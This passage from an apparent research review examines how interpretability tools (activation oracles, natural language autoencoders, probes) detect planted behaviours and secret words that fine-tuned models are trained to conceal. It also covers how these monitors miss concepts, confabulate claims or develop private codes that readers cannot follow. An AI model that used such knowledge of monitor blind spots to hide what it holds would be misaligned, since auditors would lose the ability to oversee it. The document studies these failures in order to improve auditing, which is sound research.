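Even a correctly learned behaviour can be a poor test if the training leaves obvious traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of 33 fine-tuned subjects and of the original models on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the difference at each position. Adding a scaled-up version of this average to the subject's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. For example, a subject trained on false facts about baking produced recipes when asked for a joke about a barista.

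A GPT-5 agent that received these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of subjects, compared with 39% for the best agent with only chat access. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace, so success on behaviours planted by narrow training may not carry over to behaviours a model acquires in ordinary training.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data, which greatly reduced the traces. But in one Llama model, it also weakened the planted false beliefs, so a lower detection rate can mean that there is less to detect.

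Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. They used seven training methods to plant three behaviours, including a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that subjects with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They also trained other subjects on the outputs of these models. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained subjects and 16.3% of the time in those trained on another model's outputs. Mixing in unrelated data gave no consistent benefit. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered detection twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four.

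These subjects had only about a billion parameters, and the pattern may differ in larger ones. But *AuditBench* found a similar pattern with a 70-billion-parameter model. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours in each. A score from one training method is therefore weak evidence about an explainer's general ability. Researchers should use several methods and match how often the behaviour appears. Szablewski and colleagues also had a language model look for each behaviour in the subject's ordinary outputs, and they excluded a group of subjects whose outputs revealed it.

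### Explainers that already know the answer

Researchers usually publish their planted tests, so later explainers may train on them. Claude's recital of the Mary-and-John circuit shows how this could inflate a score. Allowing several guesses makes the problem worse. An explainer that knew the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* could name ten of them without looking at the subject and succeed 71% of the time, which is higher than the success rate with the best tool. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs on 20 published subjects with secret words and gave the judge three guesses at each word. A judge that knew the list would be right 15% of the time by chance.

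The instructions can also reveal part of the answer. Schwettmann and colleagues told their explainers that a numeric function might behave differently on some interval, so they didn't test whether an explainer would look for such an interval without the hint.

Planting a new rule in each subject best protects against an explainer using prior information about the benchmark to guess the answer. Zhong and colleagues used a new tree for each subject, so that information could reveal how the benchmark works but not which rule a particular subject had learned. If the set of behaviours is already published, the researcher can run the explainer on the original model and on subjects with other planted behaviours, and count how often it names a behaviour that was not planted in them.

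## Telling a missing concept from one the explainer fails to read

When an auditor asks an activation oracle what a model is hiding, the oracle may report no secret or the wrong one. Either the model has no such secret or the oracle has missed it. Planted concepts help here too, because a researcher who knows a concept is present can count how often the explainer fails to report it.

### Oracles that miss the word they trained on

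Bersia and Gaintseva planted secret words in 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, four for each of the words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". Ten of these subjects were cooperative, meaning they gave clues to the word without writing it. The other ten were strict and had also learned to refuse when a user demanded the word. The researchers trained half of each group only on this task, and the other half on an equal mixture of the task and ordinary conversation.

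The researchers then trained activation oracles with the same recipe and training data. The oracles differed only in whether the activations during training came from the original Qwen3-8B or from one of the subjects with a secret word. In the test, each oracle received activations from a subject's reply and the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

The oracle trained on a subject that hides "leaf" was the worst at finding "leaf", even though it had the most experience with that kind of subject. The table shows exact recovery, the percentage of answers that contained the secret word, averaged over the five words for cooperative subjects trained only on the task.

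| What the subject was doing | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a subject with another word | Oracle trained on a subject with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a clue | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Thinking of the word without revealing it | 82 | 51 | 18 |
| Answering a demand for the word | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand" | 68 | 4 | 0 |
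| Answering an unrelated question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper presents the first row as an average over all five kinds of prompt, but its detailed results show that these figures come only from the requests for a clue.

To check that the failure follows the oracle's training, the researchers made a subject that hid both "leaf" and "moon" and gave its activations to several oracles. While the subject gave clues, the oracle trained on the original model assigned a probability of 0.060 to "leaf" and 0.320 to "moon". The "leaf" oracle assigned 0.011 to "leaf" and 0.239 to "moon", and the "moon" oracle assigned 0.069 to "leaf" and 0.143 to "moon". Compared with the first oracle, each of these two dropped most, proportionally, on its own word.

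An oracle trained on any of the secret-word subjects nearly always failed on neutral replies, and a blind spot for one word doesn't explain that. When a subject gives clues, an oracle can recover them by text inversion and solve the riddle. A neutral reply contains no clues, so the oracle has only the trace of the word in the activations. Training on any secret-word subject seems to have removed most of the oracles' ability to report that trace.

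The blind spot was much smaller for subjects whose training included ordinary conversation. On requests for a clue, exact recovery was 78% for the oracle trained on the original model, 73% for oracles trained on another word and 66% for those trained on the same word.

### Tracing the failure to the oracle

An oracle could miss the word because the subject's activations don't contain it, because the oracle fails to detect it, or because the oracle detects it but doesn't output it. The first explanation is unlikely for cooperative subjects giving clues, since another oracle named the word from the same activations 94% of the time.

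The word also showed up there with the logit lens. Bersia and Gaintseva averaged a subject's activations, subtracted the original model's average on the same prompts, and converted the difference into word scores. For the "leaf" subject trained only on the task, "leaf" ranked in the top ten of about 152,000 tokens while the subject gave clues. "Book" ranked lowest of the five words, at around 1,000. A word unrelated to the subject would typically rank around 78,000.

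The researchers then trained probes on the activations that an oracle computes as it writes its answer. At a late layer, these probes identified which word the subject was hiding about 93% of the time (chance is 20%), and accuracy was almost the same for every oracle. But under the logit lens at that layer, the median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the oracle trained on the original model, between 15 and 367 in oracles trained on other words, and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle. So the "leaf" oracle's activations still distinguished "leaf" subjects from the rest, but the oracle did not turn that information into the word.

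Layer ablations suggest which part of the oracle is responsible. Each oracle is Qwen3-8B plus small weight updates in all 36 layers. The researchers removed the updates from six layers at a time and measured the probability of the secret word while the subject gave clues. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised this probability by a factor of 1.5 to 3.0 in all five oracles that had trained on the same word. Removing them from the first six layers reduced it almost to zero, presumably because the oracle needs those updates to read activations at all.

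The repair worked better for "flag" than for "leaf". For "flag", the probability rose from 0.25 to about 0.73, close to the 0.76 of the oracle trained on the original model. For "leaf", it rose from 0.14 to only 0.29, compared with 0.63 for the oracle trained on the original model. Each result comes from 20 replies. The researchers tested each oracle only on its own word, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing these updates would also raise the probability of other words.

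The oracle's confidence did not reveal the failure. On clues about "leaf", the "leaf" oracle gave its top answer a probability of 0.86, slightly higher than the 0.80 from the oracle trained on the original model. An auditor who trusted only confident answers would still have accepted the wrong word.

### What the probes may have identified

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes on the subjects' activations. The probes identified the secret word, or its absence in the original model, with at least 98% accuracy in every condition, even when the subject was answering questions such as "What is 15 times 27?", where no oracle ever named the word. This accuracy does not necessarily mean that the word was present and the oracles missed it.

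The researchers warn against this conclusion because examples from the same 20 subjects appeared in both the training and test data. Fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to the secret word. A probe could learn to recognise the four "leaf" subjects by these changes and label them all "leaf". The probes inside the oracles have the same weakness.

A better test would train the probe on three of the "leaf" subjects and test it on the fourth. Bersia and Gaintseva came close by training probes on one kind of subject, such as cooperative ones, and testing them on another. They report that the probes transferred across many of these conditions, but they left out the unrelated questions, where the doubt is greatest. A variant of Hewitt and Liang's control task would also help. The researcher would assign the five labels to the 20 subjects at random. If a probe learned these labels just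 as well, its accuracy on the real ones would be poor evidence about words.

The logit lens needs no labelled examples, so it can't learn to recognise particular subjects. On unrelated questions, it ranked the secret word between about 350 and 3,800 for four of the five cooperative subjects trained only on the task. An unrelated word would rank around 75,000, so these four subjects' activations probably held a weak trace of the secret word that the oracles missed. For the fifth subject, whose word was "book", the rank was about 47,000, which is little evidence either way.

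Strict subjects, which most resemble a model that is concealing something, are harder to interpret. When a user demanded the word, those trained only on the task refused more than 90% of the time, and the oracle trained on the original model never named it. The logit lens did little or no better than chance for most words, but the probes were nearly perfect. The experiments don't show whether the word is missing from these activations and the probes tell the subjects apart by other features, or whether the word is there in a form that neither the oracle nor the logit lens can read.

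### Why training on the suspect can backfire

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot in other models. They built one oracle on a small OLMo model with a planted preference for Italian food, and another on a model with a planted fixation on submarines. The first rarely detected the food preference, even in models that had acquired it through a different training method. The second detected the food preference about as well as an oracle built on an ordinary model, but was poor at detecting the submarine fixation. Oracles built on versions of Gemma-2-9B that each had a secret word also tended to miss the word of the model they were built on.

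Their proposed explanation starts by splitting the activation for a text x into two parts:

a(x) = m + d(x)

Here m is the model's average activation and d(x) is whatever is specific to the text. The oracle's training questions are about the text, so the right answers depend only on d(x), and the oracle learns to ignore m and anything else present in every training example. If the model has a secret word or a fixation, a trace of it is present in every example, so the oracle learns to ignore that too.

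The researchers offer this as an intuition. It could also explain why Bersia and Gaintseva found a smaller blind spot when the subjects were trained on ordinary conversation, since the trace might then be less constant. Neither group tested this explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles on original models and tested them on fine-tuned versions, which avoids the problem. An auditor can't always do this, because there may be no earlier version of the model without a behaviour that emerged during pretraining. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how well an oracle performs when built on the model under study.

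### A "No" that is only a default

An explainer can also seem to miss something because of how researchers score its answers. The oracle in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that usually answered "No" had an accuracy of 0.50 on sycophancy but an AUROC of 0.83. To see how both can be true, suppose an oracle reads four sycophantic replies and four honest ones. It gives "Yes" these probabilities:

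- sycophantic replies: 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10;
- honest replies: 0.20, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05.

Every probability is below 0.5, so the oracle answers "No" eight times and is right four times. AUROC depends only on how the probabilities rank the replies, not on the cutoff. The sycophantic reply has the higher probability in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a sycophantic and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.875. With a cutoff of 0.22 instead of 0.5, the oracle would classify seven of the eight replies correctly.

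A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that one cutoff will work everywhere. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that computing AUROC within each conversation and then averaging is like allowing a different cutoff for every conversation. Testing a single cutoff requires pooling the conversations. Researchers should set the cutoff using cases with known answers and keep it fixed when the oracle reads the suspect.

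*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes an earlier failure to detect sycophancy largely to this default "No". But *Current activation oracles are hard to use* measured that failure as an AUROC of 0.60 when the oracle read the whole reply, and a default answer can't explain a low AUROC. The small sample might. With ten sycophantic and ten honest replies, the standard error is about 0.13, so the result is compatible with a true AUROC anywhere from below chance to about 0.85. A probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so its score doesn't establish that the activations contained information about sycophancy.

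### How much to show the explainer, and from where

*Building Better Activation Oracles* also tested how an oracle's performance depends on the number of tokens whose activations it receives. The oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider a step in its reasoning, and a judge scored its answers out of five. The average score rose from 1.26 with only the last token's activation to 2.10 with the last 50 tokens' activations. The oracle needed about 20 tokens to match a text-only baseline that had the full context, and it beat that baseline with 50. A researcher who used only one token would therefore have concluded that reading the activations was worse than reading the text.

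Using a wider window of tokens can also hide information from an explainer. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over a window before giving them to an NLA. As the window grew, the NLA named secret words less often, but it got better at revealing invented information until the window became longer than the invented passage. Averaging w activations leaves only 1/w of a trace that one of them carries, but it preserves a trace that they all carry and cancels out much of the unrelated content.

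The best layer varies too. For six secret words, an NLA trained on layer 24 found the word more reliably when Bazzani and Mossing gave it activations from an earlier layer.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) show how much a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) ability to detect a concept depends on which token it reads. They tested 20 secret words in each of four models, subtracting the original model's activations from those of subjects with secret words and giving the NLA the difference. At the formatting tokens before the user's message, the NLA named some words almost every time and others never. Within the message, most hit rates were below 30%, but the NLA missed far fewer words completely. The opening tokens of the reply were the least informative. An average hit rate at one position can therefore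 hide concepts that the explainer never detects there.

Methods that reduce false reports can also make an explainer give no answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a filter that samples ten answers and keeps a word only if at least eight agree. On secret words, the filter raised the share of answers that were correct from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle answered in only 19.4% of cases. It therefore named the correct word in about 18% of all cases (0.194 × 0.943). The filter suits an auditor who needs reliable positive reports, but it makes the lack of an answer much weaker evidence that a concept is absent.

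### What silence is worth

How much silence should lower an auditor's suspicion depends on two rates. Let h be the hit rate, the proportion of subjects with the concept for which the explainer reports it. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the proportion of subjects without the concept for which it reports it anyway. When the explainer reports nothing, the odds that the concept is present are multiplied by

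(1 − h) / (1 − f)

Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that a cooperative subject is hiding "leaf", and the explainer never names "leaf" by mistake. If the explainer has a hit rate of 94% and doesn't name "leaf", the probability falls to about 6%. With a hit rate of 35%, it falls only to 39%. The oracles trained on the same word had a hit rate near zero on neutral replies, so their failure to name it would leave the probability at about 50%.

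An explainer's failure to name a word can be uninformative, even when it names the word often, if its false-alarm rate is also high. The NLAs that Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested often named "book" whichever word the subject was hiding. If they named "book" equally often whether or not the subject was hiding it, an auditor would learn nothing from whether they named it.

To measure h, the researcher needs known positives, which are subjects in which they have planted the concept or something close to it. These subjects should resemble the suspect in the ways that affect the explainer. The 94% measured on cooperative subjects giving clues can't be used for strict subjects refusing a demand, on which the same kind of oracle scored zero. The hit rate also applies only to the version of the explainer that was tested. After Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained their Qwen NLA further on activation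 differences, its rate of naming secret words it hadn't trained on rose from 9.2% to 35.8%.

The sample should include many different concepts, because hundreds of replies from one subject mostly repeat the same hit or miss. Even among Bersia and Gaintseva's five words, the hit rate of same-word oracles on clues ranged from 14% to 47%. If an explainer finds all 20 of 20 independent known positives, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 known positives without a miss.

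Repeating the question to the same explainer adds less evidence than it seems to, because the answers may not be independent. At a hit rate of 35%, ten independent answers that don't mention the concept would divide the odds that it is present by about 74. But if the explainer can't read the concept, all ten answers omit it for the same reason, and the repeats add almost nothing to the first.

The researcher should vary the cutoff, tokens, layers and window on some of the known positives, choose the settings that work best, and measure h again on the rest before having the explainer read the suspect. If the explainer still reports nothing, the researcher should try a different kind of reader, since another oracle trained in the same way could miss the same concept. Two options are an oracle built on an earlier version of the subject and the logit lens applied to the difference between the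 subject and that version.

A probe can also help distinguish the two cases, provided that the researcher tests it on subjects it wasn't trained on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that narrowly trained oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, so a probe's results are a reasonable guide to what an oracle should find. A probe can also detect what another explainer leaves out. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, for example, probes detected a hint that influenced an answer but that the NLA's explanations never mentioned.

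If the second reader finds the concept and passes the checks on its own errors, the explainer has probably missed it. If the readers disagree and the one that finds the concept may be using a shortcut, as with the strict subjects, the result is undetermined. If both find nothing and have high hit rates on similar subjects, the researcher can report that the concept is probably absent from the activations tested, and give the hit rates. The subject might still store the concept in its weights and retrieve it in other situations.

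### A trace that the subject may not use

Even a sound probe result would only show that the activations contain information about the concept. Suppose a probe tested on new subjects still detected "leaf" while they worked out 15 times 27. The word has no role in the multiplication. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore describe their result on unrelated questions as a persistent trace and don't claim that the subject uses it to answer them.

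A probe learns whichever combination of numbers best predicts its labels, regardless of what the subject's later layers do with them. Those layers may use the trace in some situations and not in others. To test whether they use it, a researcher has to change or remove the trace and see whether the subject's behaviour changes. If a "leaf" subject then gave clues to some other word but still multiplied correctly, the trace would matter for the clues but not for the arithmetic.

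## Telling an invented claim from a true report

Explainers also make the opposite mistake, called confabulation, in which they report something specific that isn't there. This matters especially for NLAs, whose explanations contain many claims that nobody asked for. An NLA's reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from the explanation. A close match with the original activation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is correct, although it can seem to confirm it.

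### What the reconstruction score measures

Let h be an activation, z the explanation that the verbalizer writes for it, and ĥ(z) the activation that the reconstructor builds from z. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and train the two models to reduce the average squared distance

L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

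FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always outputs the average. If that error were 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8, and their initial training on summaries typically accounted for the first 0.3 to 0.4.

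Both distances compare vectors, so neither measures whether an explanation's claims are true. The FVE is also an average over many activations, each with an explanation that makes several claims, so it can be high even when many of those claims are false.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, show how a false claim can escape notice. Suppose an explanation mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words help to identify the activation and may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it. Someone could replace the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector, whichever claim was true.

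A claim that the reconstructor relies on may still not mean what it appears to mean. If a verbalizer swapped "approves" and "disapproves" in every explanation, and its reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction would stay the same, and so would the FVE, but a human reader would get the opposite meaning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that the same argument holds for any consistent relabelling that keeps different texts different. So no reconstruction score, however high, can show that the words have their ordinary meanings.

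Training limits such drift because NLAs start from ordinary English summaries and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that starting point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased explanations, reordered their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so their NLAs don't seem to carry much hidden information in the exact wording. But if an NLA swapped "approves" and "disapproves", a careful translation would preserve the swap, so these tests can miss a private convention about meaning.

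The score can also fail to reward a true claim. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four equally likely activations, which point left, right, up and down. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. For activations of length 1, the lowest error a reconstructor can expect after reading z is

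2 − 2‖E[h | z]‖

Left and right average to zero, so the expected error is 2, the same as without the explanation. Lek and colleagues propose a different reconstructor, Flow-NLA, which receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the explanation to remove the noise. The explanation "horizontal" helps in that task because a noisy copy might otherwise be compatible with both "right" and "up".

### Training on deliberately implausible text

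*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment in which the final score was almost independent of the claims. The experimenters trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained one in the usual way, on Claude's guesses about what a model would be attending to at a given point, and the other on guesses that Claude was asked to make implausible. After this stage, the FVE was 0.61 for the ordinary NLA and 0.33 for the implausible one. After reconstruction training, it was 0.70 and 0.68.

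Claude Opus 4.8 then divided the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each one was plausible. It rated 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the implausible NLA's. Reconstruction training had slightly raised the implausible NLA's share, from 0.08%, but had lowered the ordinary NLA's from 21%.

A reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a mostly false text if a few true words supply most of the information. Claude's implausible guesses usually still quoted the last token correctly. In a side experiment, an NLA whose initial texts contained only the closing paragraph, which describes that token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may help too. If a verbalizer tends to invent a textbook whenever the input is about exercise, the reconstructor can learn to treat "textbook" as a sign that the input is about exercise.

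The experimenters also planted an obvious habit by ending every initial text with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every explanation, but it disappeared within the first 100 rounds of reconstruction training, about an eighth of the total. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information about which one to rebuild. When they instead worked admiration for Carthage into metaphors throughout the text, mentions fell to 9% of explanations within 100 rounds and to 0.6% within 200.

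Reconstruction training can remove a fixed, irrelevant habit, but it did not remove the implausible claims, probably because they varied with the input. These results come from one small model and a modest amount of training text, so the percentages may not hold for larger NLAs.

### Useful explanations with false details

To find out which claims tend to be false, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that it could check against that text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA might give the Joseon dynasty as the theme, a king as an entity and a quotation as a detail. The text supported about 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details. Most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, the NLA named a chronicle of the dynasty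 that the passage never mentions.

The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims did more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy to be a reliable test of individual claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that the damage reflects how closely a claim relates to the subject rather than whether it is true, since the name of the wrong Korean king still points the reconstructor towards Korean kings.

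Lek and colleagues measured how useful the explanations were separately from how well the original text supported them. One judge saw only the explanation and had to answer questions about the text or pick its true continuation from ten options. A second judge saw both the explanation and the text, and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The table gives the results, as percentages, for four NLAs that Anthropic released.

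| Subject | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

One example shows how both columns can be high. The text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the person's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader can still tell from them that the text reveals somebody's real name, and two of the surnames resemble the right one.

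The researchers also retrained NLAs for three models and tracked them through training. As the FVE rose, so did an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects such as unfinished sentences. The correlations between the two were 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90, but they are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate and half of the index measures writing defects. Still, the researchers' two measures of unsupported content rose by up to 11 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or the judge.

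The explanations became more useful over the same period. To measure this, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability that a judge answered correctly after reading the matching explanation with the probability after reading the other text's explanation. The gap between the two log-probabilities grew from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. Most of this growth came from the other text's explanation becoming more misleading, so the gap overstates the gain in usefulness. With the matching explanation alone, the judge's probability for the right answer (as a geometric average) rose from about 60–67% to 68–82%, where guessing gives 50%.

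Flow-NLA kept most of the gain with fewer unsupported claims. Compared with the retrained standard NLAs, the share of claims that were unsupported fell from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus, a Swiss open model. Most claims were still unsupported, and the researchers caution that other differences between the runs may explain part of the improvement.

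An auditor often has to decide between two specific accounts, and the released NLAs help little with that. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test that set one true account against several fluent rivals, each with one or two altered claims, for about 95 conversations per model. On the test's scale, 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. A judge reading the NLA's explanation scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same judge scored between 92% and 100% when it read the transcript. When the task was only to recognise which conversation an account described, readers of Qwen's explanations or activations scored between 58% and 74%.

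### Flipping one claim at a time

A researcher can test whether the reconstruction depends on a particular claim by changing that claim and nothing else. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced each claim c with a false alternative, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and calculated

Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped)

The score r measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. A score of 0 means it matches no better than an unrelated activation would, and 1 is a perfect match. A large Δ means the reconstructor was using the claim.

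On the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, r averaged 0.84. Dingeto flipped 1,517 specific claims, and only 2.1% of the flips lowered r by more than 0.05. 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02, and 1.6% by more than 0.10. So for nearly all of these claims, the high score provides no evidence either way.

The 2% is a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence. In a related control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method recovered that topic only 28% of the time. If flips missed real dependence equally often, the true figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low. The test may also miss dependence when an explanation states a fact twice, because the reconstructor can still use the mention that wasn't flipped.

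The edits need checking. One model Dingeto used to write them changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of cases. Most of its other edits also rewrote surrounding words, which made claims look about seven times as important to the reconstruction as they were. The reported figures use edits from another model, which changed only the intended claim in 99.3% of cases. The threshold also has to exceed the noise. Of the flips that carried no signal, 95% moved the score by less than 0.017.

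The reconstructor apparently used the explanation's general topic, which many words convey together, more than its individual claims. Paraphrasing the whole explanation lowered r only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking its content words lowered it to 0.04.

The size of Δ doesn't determine whether a claim is true. A true claim can have a small Δ because it may not help the reconstructor, or because the same information may appear elsewhere in the text.

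### Wording that only the reconstructor understands

To find out how often the reconstruction depends on false claims, Dingeto needed activations with known contents. The experiment used small models trained on 120,000 invented stories, each with a person, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the person, place and object had appeared but before the activity and the ending, so it could not contain either of those.

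In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94.

| Claim in the explanation | Correct? | Fall in the score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The story is about Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied most on "paint", a false claim about something the subject hadn't read yet. The verbalizer and reconstructor had been trained together, and they seem to have learned to use "market", "mirror" and "paint" as signals for something else in the activation. Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found codes in all five standard training runs. The term doesn't imply intent to hide information.

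A second reconstructor, trained without seeing the first pair's explanations, can expose a code. It has learned what the words ordinarily mean in these stories, so a false "market" should not help it. For the kinds of claim that carried codes, the original reconstructor depended on between 53% and 89% of the claims, while the new one depended on between 8% and 23%. The new reconstructor still depended on true claims, so the drop wasn't simply due to it being worse at reconstruction.

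Codes seem to be less of a problem in the released NLAs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar swap using a reconstructor from another family of NLAs. For Qwen, the outside reconstructor did no worse in the line-ups than the original. For Gemma, the original did better than the outside one when the line-up showed the true account word for word, which suggests that the Gemma NLA uses some private conventions. Neither NLA could separate true accounts from close rivals, so codes can't be the main reason for that failure.

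### False of the text but true of the subject

So far, "false" has mostly meant that a claim disagrees with the text. But an NLA is supposed to describe the subject's activation, and a subject can represent its input incorrectly. Suppose the input is "Alice lent Bob a book" and the subject represents Bob as the lender. The claim "Bob lent the book" is then wrong about the text but right about the subject, and an auditor would want to know about the subject's error. The claim "Alice lent the book" would pass any comparison with the text, although it misdescribes the subject. The NLA's repeated mentions of Russian when Claude had received an English message also disagreed with the text, but they were probably right about Claude.

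The studies that judged explanations against a text measured how often the two disagreed, so they can't distinguish an invented claim from a true report of the model's misreading. This limit applies to the analysis of themes, entities and details, to the implausible NLA, and to the percentages from Lek and colleagues, who also left out claims about hidden computation because their judge couldn't assess them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state the same limit on their own results. Even so, most of the false claims are probably inventions, because capable models seldom misread most of the names in ordinary prose, and three different real names for one person can't all be right.

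A test intended to check claims about the subject can also end up checking only claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a series of multiple-choice questions with one option marked in each, and checked whether the NLA correctly reported whether the marks indicated right or wrong answers. Anyone who knows the answers can check that by reading the questions. Bazzani and Mossing avoided this problem in their misleading-mark task, where the right answer depended on how the subject behaved without the mark.

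A probe can help show whether the subject or the explainer made the error. In the book example, a researcher would train the probe on activations from many other sentences to identify who lent something to whom, then check its accuracy on sentences it hasn't seen. If the probe then reads "Bob" from the disputed activation, the subject has probably confused the two people, and the NLA's report is accurate. If it reads "Alice", the NLA has probably invented its claim. If the probe does poorly on the unseen sentences, its result doesn't show which model made the error.

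In Dingeto's stories, for example, probes could reliably read the person's name, which the subject model needed later, but the NLAs' explanations were correct about that kind of detail in only 44% to 96% of cases, depending on the training run. The information was in the activation, so the wrong names came from the NLAs.

The activity and the ending were not in the activation, so every claim about them was invented. In one run, 698 of 800 such claims were false. The other 102 were correct, about as many as guessing among eight options would produce. Checking the claims against the text would have counted those 102 as true reports.

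Dingeto also used probes to flag false claims automatically, whenever a probe was more than 90% confident of a different answer. Of 733 false claims about details that the subject had already read, the probes flagged 27. They raised no false alarms, but they were too uncertain to judge 63% of the claims about those details. They were limited by how clearly the activations held the information. Dingeto's remedy is to train the subject itself so that chosen details stay readable. In Pythia-160M, this raised a probe's AUROC for ranking true claims above false ones from 0.823 to 0.965. However, the researcher has to choose the details in advance, and most of the benefit disappears within a few hundred steps of further training. The method is also of little use to someone auditing a finished model.

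The logit lens offers a partial check for a finished model. Dingeto took 316 false claims for which the true value was a single token. That token was among the subject's top 50 in only 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA reads, but in 10.1% near the end of the network. In those 10.1%, the subject's later layers still promoted the right value, which makes a misreading less likely. The other cases could be misreadings, inventions, or information that the logit lens can't detect.

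Researchers can also add a concept's vector to the subject's activation, which makes a claim about that concept true of the activation but false of the text. Bazzani and Mossing did this with 58 concepts and checked whether the NLA's explanations mentioned them. An NLA whose explanations cover only what the text contains would fail this test.

They ran this test after trying to make their NLAs more factual. For the last 50 rounds of training, a judge rewarded claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalised false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially and results on most other tests changed little, but the NLAs became less likely to report the added concepts. The reward may be responsible, because it trains an NLA to make claims the text supports, and the text doesn't support an added concept. Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the source text could have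 this effect. For the same reason, an NLA could leave out a subject's misreading of the text. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged.

Many of the most important claims, such as those about the subject's motives, can't be checked against the text or a probe. Šekrst and Geld suggest measuring how often an NLA is wrong on checkable claims and treating that rate as the minimum chance of error for the rest. This is sensible caution, but the measured rate isn't a strict lower bound. They acknowledge that the two rates may differ, and some claims counted as errors because they contradict the text may accurately report the subject's misreading of it.

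### Repetition and resampling

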